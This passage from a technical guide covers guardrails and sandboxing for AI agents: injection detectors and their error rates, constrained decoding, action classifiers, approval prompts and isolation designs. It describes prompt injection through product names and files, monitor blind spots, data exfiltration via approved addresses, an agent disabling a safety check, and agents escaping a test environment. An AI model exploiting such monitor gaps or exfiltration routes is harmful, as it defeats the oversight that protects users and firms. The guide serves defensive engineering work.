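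Many guardrails use a classifier, a model trained to score each text on, for example, how likely it is to contain an injection. The application flags any text that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

Tool results need screening as well as the customer's message. On a marketplace, sellers write the product names, so looking up order 48213 returns text that a stranger wrote. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tests fifteen downloadable detectors on this kind of text. Liu first replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model, so that every result was harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data (for τ-bench, in the product names) and replayed the calls. Any result that changed contained an attack. A third benchmark, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and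 answers to programming questions.

The table shows five of the detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. The last three use the threshold at which the detector flags 1% of the harmless texts in that benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
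|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard gave the message "Password updated" the maximum score of 1.00. Such false alarms add up because an agent reads several results per task, and a single false alarm can stop it. If errors were independent, even a 1% false alarm rate would give a task with ten tool calls about a 10% chance of stopping for no reason (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

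A buyer who looked only at the BIPIA results would have chosen PIGuard, which caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data, which probably explains its BIPIA score. False-alarm rates were much more consistent across the two agent benchmarks than detection rates were. A firm can easily measure its own false-alarm rate by running a detector over a few thousand of its own harmless tool results. The detection rates are upper bounds because none of the attacks were tailored to the detector.

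### When most flags are false alarms

Even a good classifier can be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and a classifier detects 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags 95 of the 100 harmful messages and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its 1,094 flags are correct.

In general, if π is the share of messages that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right (the precision) is

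πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Perfect detection would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. When harmful messages are rare, a buyer gains more from a lower false-alarm rate than from the last few percentage points of detection, provided the guardrail still catches enough attacks to be useful.

Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the application blocks every flagged message, it turns away 999 honest customers to stop 95 harmful messages. If an employee spends three minutes reviewing each flag, the reviews take 55 hours. The refund assistant would take ten months to receive 100,000 messages, so the reviews would take five or six hours a month.

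*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which works through a similar example, suggests checking only high-value decisions, where harmful cases are likely to be more common. About 20,000 of the retailer's 100,000 requests would be for refunds above £50. If 80 of the 100 harmful messages were among them, a guardrail that checked only those requests would catch 76 and raise about 199 false alarms. Precision would rise to 28%, but the guardrail would not check the other 20 harmful messages.

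Published precision figures are easy to misread because precision depends on how common the bad cases are. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model that judged whether agents had gone rogue caught 95.4% of rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. About 60% of its alerts were right when 8.1% of the test cases were rogue. If only 0.1% were rogue, fewer than 2% of alerts would be right at the same error rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.879 for one detector, meaning it usually scored an attacked run higher than a comparison run. Yet when 2% of runs were attacks, it raised about twelve false alerts for every true one.

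False-alarm rates differ between products. On one set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports 2.2% for OpenAI's Moderation service, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. The paper's own competing tool had a rate of 1.6%. A low rate can also mean that a guardrail flags very little, harmful or not, so it needs to be compared with the detection rate. *SoK* (2025), a systematic comparison of guardrails, found that none was best on all four of detection, speed, memory use and false alarms.

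Harmless text that resembles an attack causes many of the errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the false-alarm rate of IBM's Granite guardrail on ordinary prompts rose from 1.77% when they contained one word typical of injections to 10.62% when they contained three. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a layered defence wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved passages, mostly technical documentation that read like instructions. A retailer's product manuals could cause the same problem, because they contain many sentences like "reset the device and delete all saved settings".

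### Labelling text from outsiders

The seller's product name passes the filter, and the application adds it to the context window between markers that identify it as data. Like the written warnings that McCauley and colleagues tested, these markers depend on the model's training. The application may also repeat the customer's request after the outside text, so that it comes last before the model's reply. In *PromptArmor* (2025), repeating the request reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 54.53% to 29.89%. This is a large improvement for one extra line of text, but nearly a third of the attacks still work.

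Labels are more dependable when the application's code also uses them. If the code records that a seller's text has entered the conversation, it can require a person's approval for later refunds, even if the model ignores the labels. This applies David C's rule that a model's privileges should match the text it is processing.

### Restricting the form of the output

The refund tool needs a proposal it can read. The retailer's developers write a schema, a formal description of the permitted output. It requires an action ("refund", "escalate" or "decline"), an order number of five digits and an amount in pounds. With constrained decoding, the software that runs the model enforces the schema while the model is generating text:

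1. It works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema.
2. The model calculates a probability for every token, as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of each disallowed token to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1.
4. It picks a token from those that remain, adds it to the output and repeats the process.

An allowed token with probability P now has probability P/Z, where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose that, at the action field, the model gives "refund" 0.60, "reimburse" 0.25, "escalate" 0.10 and other tokens 0.05. If the schema allows only "refund" and "escalate", Z is 0.70, and their probabilities become 0.86 and 0.14. Disallowed tokens such as "reimburse" get probability 0, regardless of the probability the model gave them.

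The schema accepts both of these outputs:

`{"action": "refund", "order": "48213", "amount": 35.00}`

`{"action": "refund", "order": "48231", "amount": 350.00}`

The second has an order number that the model invented and ten times the price of the kettle. The guarantee covers only the form.

Constraining the output can hide an error. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of a model that would have written "89,000" where the format forbids commas. With the comma blocked, the model may write "890000", which is ten times too large. Without the constraint, the next program would have rejected "89,000" and someone would have noticed.

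A tighter schema can exclude some wrong values. The application knows who has signed in, so it can write a new schema for each conversation that lists only that customer's orders. The model then can't invent an order number, though it can still pick the wrong one from the list. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested restrictions based on what was known about the answer, such as its exact number of letters, and accuracy rose by up to 17.4%. The permitted values must include the correct answer. If the customer asks about an order from someone else's account, the model has to name a wrong order unless the list includes a "none of these" option.

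### Coverage and answer quality

Constrained decoding guarantees the form only if the software handles every feature of the schema. Geng, Cooper and colleagues tested six frameworks on a collection of 9,558 real schemas and counted how often each produced valid output. These are some of the results:

| Framework | Function calls | Easier GitHub schemas | Hard GitHub schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 65% | 13% |
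| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% |

OpenAI's low figures come mostly from schemas its service rejected. For the schemas it accepted in these three sets, the output was valid at least 97% of the time. XGrammar accepted more schemas but sometimes didn't enforce all their constraints. On a separate test suite, it let invalid output through in 38 of 45 categories of schema features. Developers can see during development that a schema has been rejected, but they may not notice a silently ignored constraint until something breaks. The application should therefore validate the finished output even when the framework is supposed to guarantee that it follows the schema.

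The Guidance project hosts the benchmark, and its own framework performed best. The commercial services also ran different models from the open frameworks, so their results aren't directly comparable. These services may support more features now than in January 2025. All the frameworks handled simple tool calls like the refund proposal with little trouble.

Researchers have disagreed about whether constraints make answers worse. Several earlier studies found that models reasoned less accurately when they had to produce JSON. Nguyen and colleagues argue that blocking disallowed tokens doesn't cause this. If the correct answer is permitted and has probability P without the constraint, its probability with the constraint is P/(Z₁Z₂…Z_T), where each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step. No Z exceeds 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall. The proof assumes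 the same prompt, reasoning and output format in both cases, and it counts an answer in an unreadable format as wrong. In their tests of eleven open-weight models with a fixed prompt and format, constrained output matched or beat unconstrained output. Geng, Cooper and colleagues also found small gains, such as a rise from 80.1% to as much as 83.8% on school mathematics problems.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that when models under 3 billion parameters have to reason inside a rigid format, keeping to the format takes up capacity they need for the problem. The fix is to let the model reason in free text and enforce the format only for the final answer. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), this approach kept every output valid and added only 5 to 20 tokens.

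### Comparing the output with records

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often well-formed output contains wrong values. It tested 21 models on extracting facts from supplied text into JSON. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, produced valid output 99.3% of the time, but 79.8% of its values were correct, and fewer than half of its answers were correct in every field. The highest share of correct values from any model was 83.0% on ordinary text and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

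These figures somewhat overstate the problem because the researchers turned reasoning off where they could and gave no credit to a model that wrote "United States" where the answer key had "American". Their company also has a model in the ranking. But constrained decoding would not have corrected the wrong values. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) used it to bring five small models to 100% valid output on 14 tasks, but one of them still wrote an email whose entire body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

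A validator is code that checks the contents of the output against data the model can't change. The retailer's payment service already does this for refunds. Other validators check that an invoice's lines add up to its total, that a delivery date isn't in the past, or that a quoted sentence appears in the policy it cites. When a record already holds the answer, using the record is better than asking the model. For a full refund, the payment service can take the amount from the order.

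When validation fails, the application can return the error to the model and request another answer. It should limit the number of retries, because repeated attempts may eventually produce a wrong value that passes validation. After two or three failures, a person can take over.

Using a second language model as the validator brings back false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that check whether citations are real. If 2% of citations were bad, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. A lookup in a complete list of orders doesn't raise such false alarms, so a language model should check only what a lookup can't.

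The program that receives the model's output should treat it like text typed by a stranger, because some of it may be. A seller's product name can pass through the model into a reply, a database query or a command. If the website inserts the reply as raw HTML, the customer's browser may run code that the seller wrote. The website should display the reply as plain text or remove all HTML except approved formatting. For output that goes into a database query, parameterised queries still prevent injection. The application should also give the model a choice of fixed operations instead of running commands the model has written, unless a sandbox contains the damage.

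### Checking the proposed action

An action can pass every validator and still be wrong. If the seller's text causes the model to refund the customer's television instead of the kettle, the refund passes because the television order exists, belongs to the customer and has the right price. The remaining check is whether the action matches the customer's request, which often requires judgement.

Anthropic uses a classifier in Claude Code to check the agent's actions. In one of its examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier blocks the deletion because the user may have meant a different job, and this one could belong to someone else. It also blocks an agent from retrying a failed deployment with the safety check switched off.

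mbgsec (2026), a security blog, quotes Anthropic's error rates for this system, which works in two stages. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A second stage then reviews the flagged actions. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. This trade-off is built into the design, because the system blocks an action only if both stages object, so the second stage can remove false alarms but can't recover anything the first one missed. There were only 52 real cases of overstepping, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

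Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent released as a research preview in October 2026, combines several such checks. It works through a cloud computer and browser, drafting messages and doing business tasks while the user is away. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* describes what happens when Duet proposes an action:

- An automated check, separate from the model doing the task, assesses whether the action matches the user's intent.
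- For payments, deletions and potentially sensitive messages, the user gets an approval card showing the action, its destination and its content. The card is also outside the model, so nothing the agent reads on a web page can answer it.
- A classifier searches outgoing messages and browser uploads for sensitive information. If it blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for approval.

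Some actions, such as trading securities or moving money between bank accounts, remain prohibited even if the user approves.

Anthropic says the checks may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages, and the report gives no error rates. The approval card also depends on the user reading it. Anthropic says Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests multiplied. Duet's designers have to choose which actions need a card, as the retailer does when it sets the limit for a manager's approval.

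### Releasing or refusing

If every check passes, the payment service refunds £35. The application should release the reply only after the refund succeeds, since otherwise the customer could receive a promise of a refund that the payment service then declines.

When a check fails, the application can refuse the request, remove part of the text, ask the model for another draft or pass the case to a person. Anthropic describes adding instructions to Claude's system prompt when a classifier suspects that a user wants spam or malware. The application can also switch to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" once triggered such a downgrade in Claude Fable 5. The user still gets an answer after a downgrade, so a false alarm does less harm than if it led to a refusal.

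The calling program also has to detect the refusal. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* documents an image filter that responds to a blocked request with status code 200, the web's usual signal for success, and puts the reason for the block in the response body. A program that reads only the status code would treat the blocked request as completed. The architect must also decide which requests can go ahead when a guardrail is offline, such as a question about opening hours, and which should wait, such as a payment.

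Checks on single requests don't catch misuse spread over several. A claim for a broken kettle looks normal unless it is the twentieth from the same address. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a service that searches stored conversations for patterns and alerts the client company's security team. The retailer's count of claims per customer is a simple version of this.

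### When the guardrail is also a black box

Many guardrails are language models, so they are black boxes too. They can still be useful because their job is narrower than the main model's. A guardrail checks one thing, such as whether an action matches a request, and a firm can measure its errors on labelled examples and adjust the threshold. If it can only output "allow" or "block", an attacker who manipulates it can get an action approved but can't use it to propose a new one.

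The guardrail can also read different text from the model it checks. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before its action classifier reads the record, mbgsec reports, because the agent might write a persuasive but false justification, such as claiming that the user had already approved the action. A model that grades its own work lacks this protection. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. By Anthropic's figures, it identified 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged. That percentage doesn't include harm that both missed. Anthropic uses these assessments for monitoring and relies on other safeguards to block requests.

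Separation helps less when the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the acting model obeys 2% of injected instructions and the guardrail misses 5% of them. If the errors are independent, 0.1% get past both. But if the guardrail misses half of the instructions the acting model obeys, 1% get through, ten times as many, even though each model's error rate is unchanged. Two models from the same supplier may share training data and therefore fail on the same inputs. An injection in the product name may reach both models, and neither can determine whether the kettle was really broken when it arrived.

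Using a different supplier's model for the guardrail may reduce the overlap between its failures and the acting model's, but won't remove it. Liu tested two general-purpose language models as judges alongside the fifteen detectors, and every approach missed whole classes of attack outside its training. Measuring the overlap requires collecting cases in which the acting model failed and counting how many the guardrail catches, because the guardrail's average detection rate doesn't measure it.

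According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic says neither classifiers nor system prompts can guarantee an agent's behaviour. The retailer should therefore set its £50 refund limit as if it had no guardrail.

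## Sandboxing models that run code and use tools

The retailer's refund assistant can request only operations that programmers wrote for it, so a payment limit and a database permission guard against most of the damage it could do. Other agents write and run their own programs, and nobody can list in advance what those programs will do. A coding agent asked to fix the checkout page may write a script, run it, read the error and try again dozens of times. The application can check the command that starts each script. But NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) explains that the application can't follow what the script does once it is running or what other programs it starts. A sandbox limits what the script and those other programs can reach.

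### What goes inside the sandbox

The model only produces text, so it hardly needs containing. Surrounding software, often called the harness, carries out its tool calls. The sandbox therefore belongs around the code and tools that the model triggers, while the model and the harness can run elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes a hosted service that at first ran the harness, the session log and the code Claude wrote in one container, an isolated package of a program and the files it needs. If the container failed, the customer lost the session. The container also held credentials, so an injected instruction only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose them.

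Anthropic moved the harness and the log out of the container. The harness now requests a container as it would any other tool, and only when a task needs one. If the container dies, the model receives an error message and the harness can start another. Sessions that run no code no longer wait for a container, and the median wait for the first token of a reply fell by about 60%, while the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

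### Personal agents and shared agents

A personal agent runs on an employee's machine, usually with access to that employee's files, passwords and network. Octopus Deploy, which sells software deployment tools, contrasts personal agents with shared agents, which a company builds for one job and hosts for many users. A shared agent's tools are ordinary web services, which the company already knows how to secure with logins, permissions and logs. The coding agent that the retailer's developers run on their laptops is a personal agent, and the refund assistant is a shared one.

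Casperson concludes in *Sandboxing local AI Agents* that shared agents need no sandbox as long as their tools are secure. Personal agents do need one, because they may be able to delete anything the employee can delete and send out anything the employee can read.

Many shared agents don't meet Casperson's condition. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) reports on six months of tests by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Most of the agents the team encountered were connected to a chat service. Those it could exploit typically had the same faults: anyone could use them, their tools could run arbitrary code, nothing restricted their network connections, and they held secrets in plain text. Several held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network.

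Such an agent is hosted like a shared agent but has a personal agent's access. The architect therefore has to assess each tool separately. If the retailer gives a shared agent a tool that writes and runs code to chart sales data, that tool needs a sandbox even if the order lookup does not. A tool that only writes files may need one too, because another program might later run those files.

### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

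Programs access the disk, the network and each other through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls.

With process limits, the program uses the host machine's kernel, which blocks some of the program's requests. Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock and bubblewrap on Linux work this way. They add little delay, but someone has to adjust the settings for each program. According to the documentation of gVisor, an open-source sandbox, a configuration general enough for most programs has to leave most of the kernel exposed.

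A container gives the program its own installed software and its own view of the files and running processes, but the program still shares the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that run on clusters of servers, warns that a single flaw in that kernel is enough to let a program escape its container.

gVisor puts a second kernel in between, which runs as an ordinary program on the host. If code in the sandbox asks for its process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table and the host's kernel never receives the request. Other requests do need the host, and gVisor then makes a limited set of calls on the code's behalf. Software that relies on a kernel feature gVisor hasn't rebuilt can't use that feature.

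A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. A program called a hypervisor uses the processor's hardware support to isolate the virtual machine from the host. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts faster.

| Sandbox | Kernel the code uses | What an escape would require | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The host's, with some requests refused | A flaw in the part of the host's kernel still open to the program | Settings fitted to each program |
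| Container | The host's | A flaw in the host's kernel | Downloading and setting up the software |
| gVisor | gVisor's own, running as a program on the host | Flaws in both gVisor and the host's kernel | Slower system calls and some incompatible software |
| Virtual machine | Its own | A flaw in the hypervisor | Reserved memory and a second kernel to start |

The sources disagree about gVisor's place in this order. Its documentation calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation but claims that gVisor offers comparable security with less waste. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to anything that fully shares the host's kernel, but considers its guarantees different from those of full virtualisation and potentially weaker. Prasakis (2026), who built a microVM sandbox for Macs, accepts in *SideKernel* that containers are weaker than microVMs. He leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because the answer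 depends on which attacks are considered. These arguments concern the products' design, not how often attackers escape from them.

The choice of sandbox also depends on what else is on the machine. When a server runs code for a thousand customers, one escape could expose all of them, and cloud companies such as Amazon use microVMs for that work. A container may be enough for an analyst's script that runs alone on a spare server with no passwords stored on it.

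None of these products protects what the firm puts inside the sandbox or connects to it. According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker who controls code in a gVisor sandbox still has access to everything the sandbox's settings allow. Prasakis distinguishes the boundary between the sandbox and the host from the boundary between the sandbox and the outside world. A stronger kernel boundary protects the host, but it won't stop code from sending a customer list to a stranger if the list is in the sandbox and the network is open.

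### NVIDIA's nine controls

NVIDIA's January guidance lists three controls as mandatory and six as recommended. The "workspace" is the folder where the agent is supposed to work.

| Control | Status | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known-good addresses | Mandatory | Stolen data and remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Planted code that runs later, outside the sandbox |
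| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | Changes to the agent's own rules and start-up commands |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Searches for secrets and other useful information |
| Sandbox the whole programming tool and everything it starts | Recommended | Features that run outside the sandbox |
| Separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's by virtualisation | Recommended | Flaws in the host's kernel |
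| Ask for approval every time an action would break the isolation rules | Recommended | Old approvals that let a later attack through |
| Give the agent only the secrets its task needs, preferably out of its reach | Recommended | Theft of unrelated credentials |
| Destroy or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | A build-up of secrets, code and private data |

The ranking is the red team's expert judgement, based on its experience of attacking such systems, rather than a measured comparison. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* repeats the first three as non-negotiable for the university's developers.

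NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but does not require one. A virtual machine with an open network therefore does not meet NVIDIA's minimum, though Seatbelt could if it had the right file and network rules.

### Files

A coding agent has to change files in its workspace. Some files outside the workspace contain commands that the computer runs automatically, for instance when the user next opens a terminal. An agent that can write to such a file can run code outside its sandbox without breaking through the kernel boundary. Configuration files inside the workspace can have the same effect, so NVIDIA wants only the user to be able to change them, by hand. It wants the agent blocked from changing them even with approval.

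For everything else, NVIDIA suggests four tiers:

1. The company keeps a list of sensitive files that no employee's approval can open.
2. The agent can read and write freely in its workspace, apart from configuration files.
3. The company allows specific exceptions that a task needs, such as reading one particular key.
4. The sandbox refuses anything else unless the user approves that one case.

Read access is easier to overlook because reading a file doesn't damage it. The operating-system sandbox in Claude Code permits reads, limits writes to the workspace and denies network access by default. This is workable while the network stays closed, but the agent could send anything it can read to any address the user opens. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out sensitive files,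 and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

The firm can also vary what the agent may do with each folder. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can open a folder with read-only access, with read and write access, or with write access but no permission to delete. A guide from the University of Cambridge shows developers how to add extra read-only folders to a microVM sandbox and warns that each one lets the agent read more. For the retailer's chart tool, a read-only copy of the sales figures and an empty folder for the charts would be enough.

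### Network access

NVIDIA recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those to the few addresses a task requires. It also advises limiting DNS lookups, which find a website's numerical address, to designated servers, because lookups can be used to send data out.

In the July assessment, the red team had to do everything through the agent itself when it had strict egress controls, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. They could still often obtain credentials because the agent repeated them in the chat. Egress controls don't inspect the model's reply, because it reaches the user by a different route from the sandbox's own connections.

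Closing the network is hardest for agents that write code, because programs depend on packages of existing code that developers usually download from the internet. The firm could install the necessary packages beforehand if it knew what they were. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 6,833 sessions in which agents ran code over several turns. In 30.8% of them, the agent imported new packages after its first turn, because it chose each step after seeing the result of the last. A firm that installed only what the first script needed would therefore interrupt nearly a third of such sessions.

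A firm can give the sandbox network access to package sites, but anyone can publish a package, and installing one can run code. NVIDIA recommends allowing installation only from repositories the firm has validated. For other addresses, the Cambridge guide tells developers to look up the blocked request in a log and allow the domain only if the project needs it.

### Credentials

Ordinary server programs often receive their passwords as environment variables, which are values the operating system passes to a program when it starts. This is reasonable when only the firm's own code runs on the server. But an agent that can run commands can print those values, and the red team found working credentials in them, as well as in command histories and project files.

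The safer arrangement keeps the credential outside the sandbox. In SideKernel, a small program on the host intercepts the agent's requests to the model's supplier and adds the key. The key enters the sandbox only if the user first logs in there, and SideKernel then deletes it. Anthropic's hosted service keeps customers' credentials in a vault. A proxy, a program that relays requests, fetches the right credential for each tool call and contacts the outside service, so neither the sandbox nor the harness ever holds the credential.

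A proxy that attaches credentials to the agent's requests prevents the agent from copying them but not from using them. If the proxy attaches an administrator's key to every database request, the agent can still delete the database. NVIDIA therefore recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, which the firm revokes when the task ends. Anthropic considers narrow permissions insufficient alone because they rely on a guess about what a capable model can't do with limited access. A firm can use both the proxy and narrow permissions, since they address different failures.

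Old sandboxes also hold credentials, code and documents from earlier work. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a shared one could carry data from one user to the next. NVIDIA also accepts rebuilding the sandbox on a schedule, such as weekly for a virtual machine. Neither approach removes an injected instruction that has got into a memory file or shared folder, since the next session loads it again.

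### Anthropic's three designs

In its May 2026 account, Anthropic compares how it contains three products. The claude.ai website runs Claude's code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code works on a developer's own machine, inside Seatbelt or bubblewrap, and asks the developer to approve actions that the sandbox would block. Claude Cowork also works on the user's machine but runs code in a virtual machine that can open only the folders the user has selected.

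| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Temporary container on a server | Operating-system limits, with human approval | Local virtual machine |
| Cost | Starting a container | Very little delay | Starting a full virtual machine |
| Dependence on the user | None | The user must understand shell commands | None for individual commands |
| Reach of damage | The temporary container | The local workspace | The folders the user has shared |

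The differences follow from who uses each product and what they need. A website visitor who wants a chart doesn't need Claude to touch their computer, so Anthropic can run the code on its own servers and delete the files after the session. Developers need an agent that works on their files, and most can read a command and judge whether it is dangerous. Anthropic doesn't expect that of the office workers who use Cowork, so it gave them a boundary that doesn't depend on how they answer permission prompts.

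Cowork's users still decide what to share. If someone shares a folder that holds the company's only copy of its accounts, the virtual machine won't protect those accounts. Users also widen the possible damage when they add connectors, which give the agent access to services such as email.

Anthropic later loosened the design. The harness had originally run inside the virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made the whole product unusable. Anthropic moved it onto the host, where Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault. It also moved out local tool servers, which are programs that connect the agent to other software on the machine, because some of them had to reach databases and other processes there. Anthropic judges that moving the harness had minimal effect, since the code Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine. The local tool servers now run outside it,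 and each company's administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

### What approval prompts catch

Claude Code originally had no sandbox and asked the developer before every file change, command and network connection. Anthropic attributes the 93% approval rate mentioned earlier to what it calls approval fatigue from this stream of prompts. The percentage alone doesn't prove that, because a perfectly careful user would also have approved 93% of the commands if that share were harmless.

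Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people reject dangerous commands when asked for permission. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

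An automated check, the action classifier described in the previous section, blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. From these counts one can work out what the two would achieve together:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

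A system that stopped every command flagged by either the classifier or the human reviewer would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. The reviewers caught 13.6% of the commands overall, but only 5% of those the classifier missed. On this evidence, a person who clicks through prompts is a poor backup for a classifier.

The testers in the experiment worked in an artificial environment, where deleting a file did no real harm, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects. Anthropic also paid for the study and sells the product that the results favour. But other figures from Claude Code fit the same explanation. By August 2026 users were approving 97% of permission prompts, yet they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Perhaps people do review an agent's work when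 they are asked rarely and about something they care about. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission prompts switched off.

Anthropic reports that the operating-system sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. This figure measures interruptions, not harm, although the sandbox also enforces its limits when nobody is paying attention. Fewer prompts may not restore much vigilance, since the testers rejected few even early on.

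The automated check caught about 83% of the 52 real cases of overstepping mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that in most of the misses its staff examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a small outside test, built around deliberately vague requests, in which the check missed a much larger share of cases than Anthropic reported.

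Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The comparison wasn't controlled, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

All of these approval figures except those from the outside test come from Anthropic or from studies it commissioned. Anthropic describes the check as one layer inside a sandbox and still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

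NVIDIA's advice to request fresh approval for every exception works only if exceptions are rare. A remembered approval can let a later attack through, as NVIDIA says, but people stop reading the prompts when asked every time. The firm therefore has to allow routine actions in advance and save prompts for the few that matter.

### Data that left by permitted routes

Anthropic learned most from two cases in which data left a system that was working as designed. One was the February 2026 exercise described earlier, in which a deceived employee's request led Claude Code to send data out in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect, and an approval prompt would have gone to the same employee. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outgoing connections work in this situation.

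In the other case, which an outside researcher reported, data left Claude Cowork through an approved address. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's own service to function, so its egress control allowed that address. A file with hidden instructions led Claude to send other files from the user's folder to an outsider's account on the same service. The control let the files through because their destination was on its approved list.

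An allowed address therefore gives the agent every function available there. If the retailer allows access to a code-sharing website so that its agent can download examples, the agent can also upload files to any account on that website. *Sandlock* (2026) presents a sandbox for agents' code and proposes rules that distinguish between types of request and between pages within a website. It reports that none of the tools it compared offered such rules, which could permit downloads from the code-sharing site and refuse uploads. Anthropic instead fixed the problem by having a proxy in the virtual machine accept only requests that carry that session's own access token, so files can't go to someone else's account.

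Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported a separate group of three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had said whether to trust the project. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before reading a project's settings.

Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, gVisor and the Linux system call filter held up in all of these products, while its own software around them failed. A plausible explanation is that skilled attackers have been testing the standard components for far longer. The evidence is one company's account of the failures it knows about, and well-tested isolation can fail too. Prasakis cites the 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents exploited a chain of flaws to escape a test environment and reach Hugging Face. Still, it is sound advice for a firm to use established isolation software, keep its own additions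 small and concentrate its security review on them.

### What isolation costs

A sandbox takes time to start. Sivaraman and colleagues measured a start time of 17.4 seconds for a container with three large packages when the server had no copy of its files. Downloading and unpacking the packages, rather than isolation, took 15.0 of those seconds. With the files already on the server, loading one of the packages still took between 2.74 and 7.28 seconds. When they restored a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with the package already loaded, the sandbox was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

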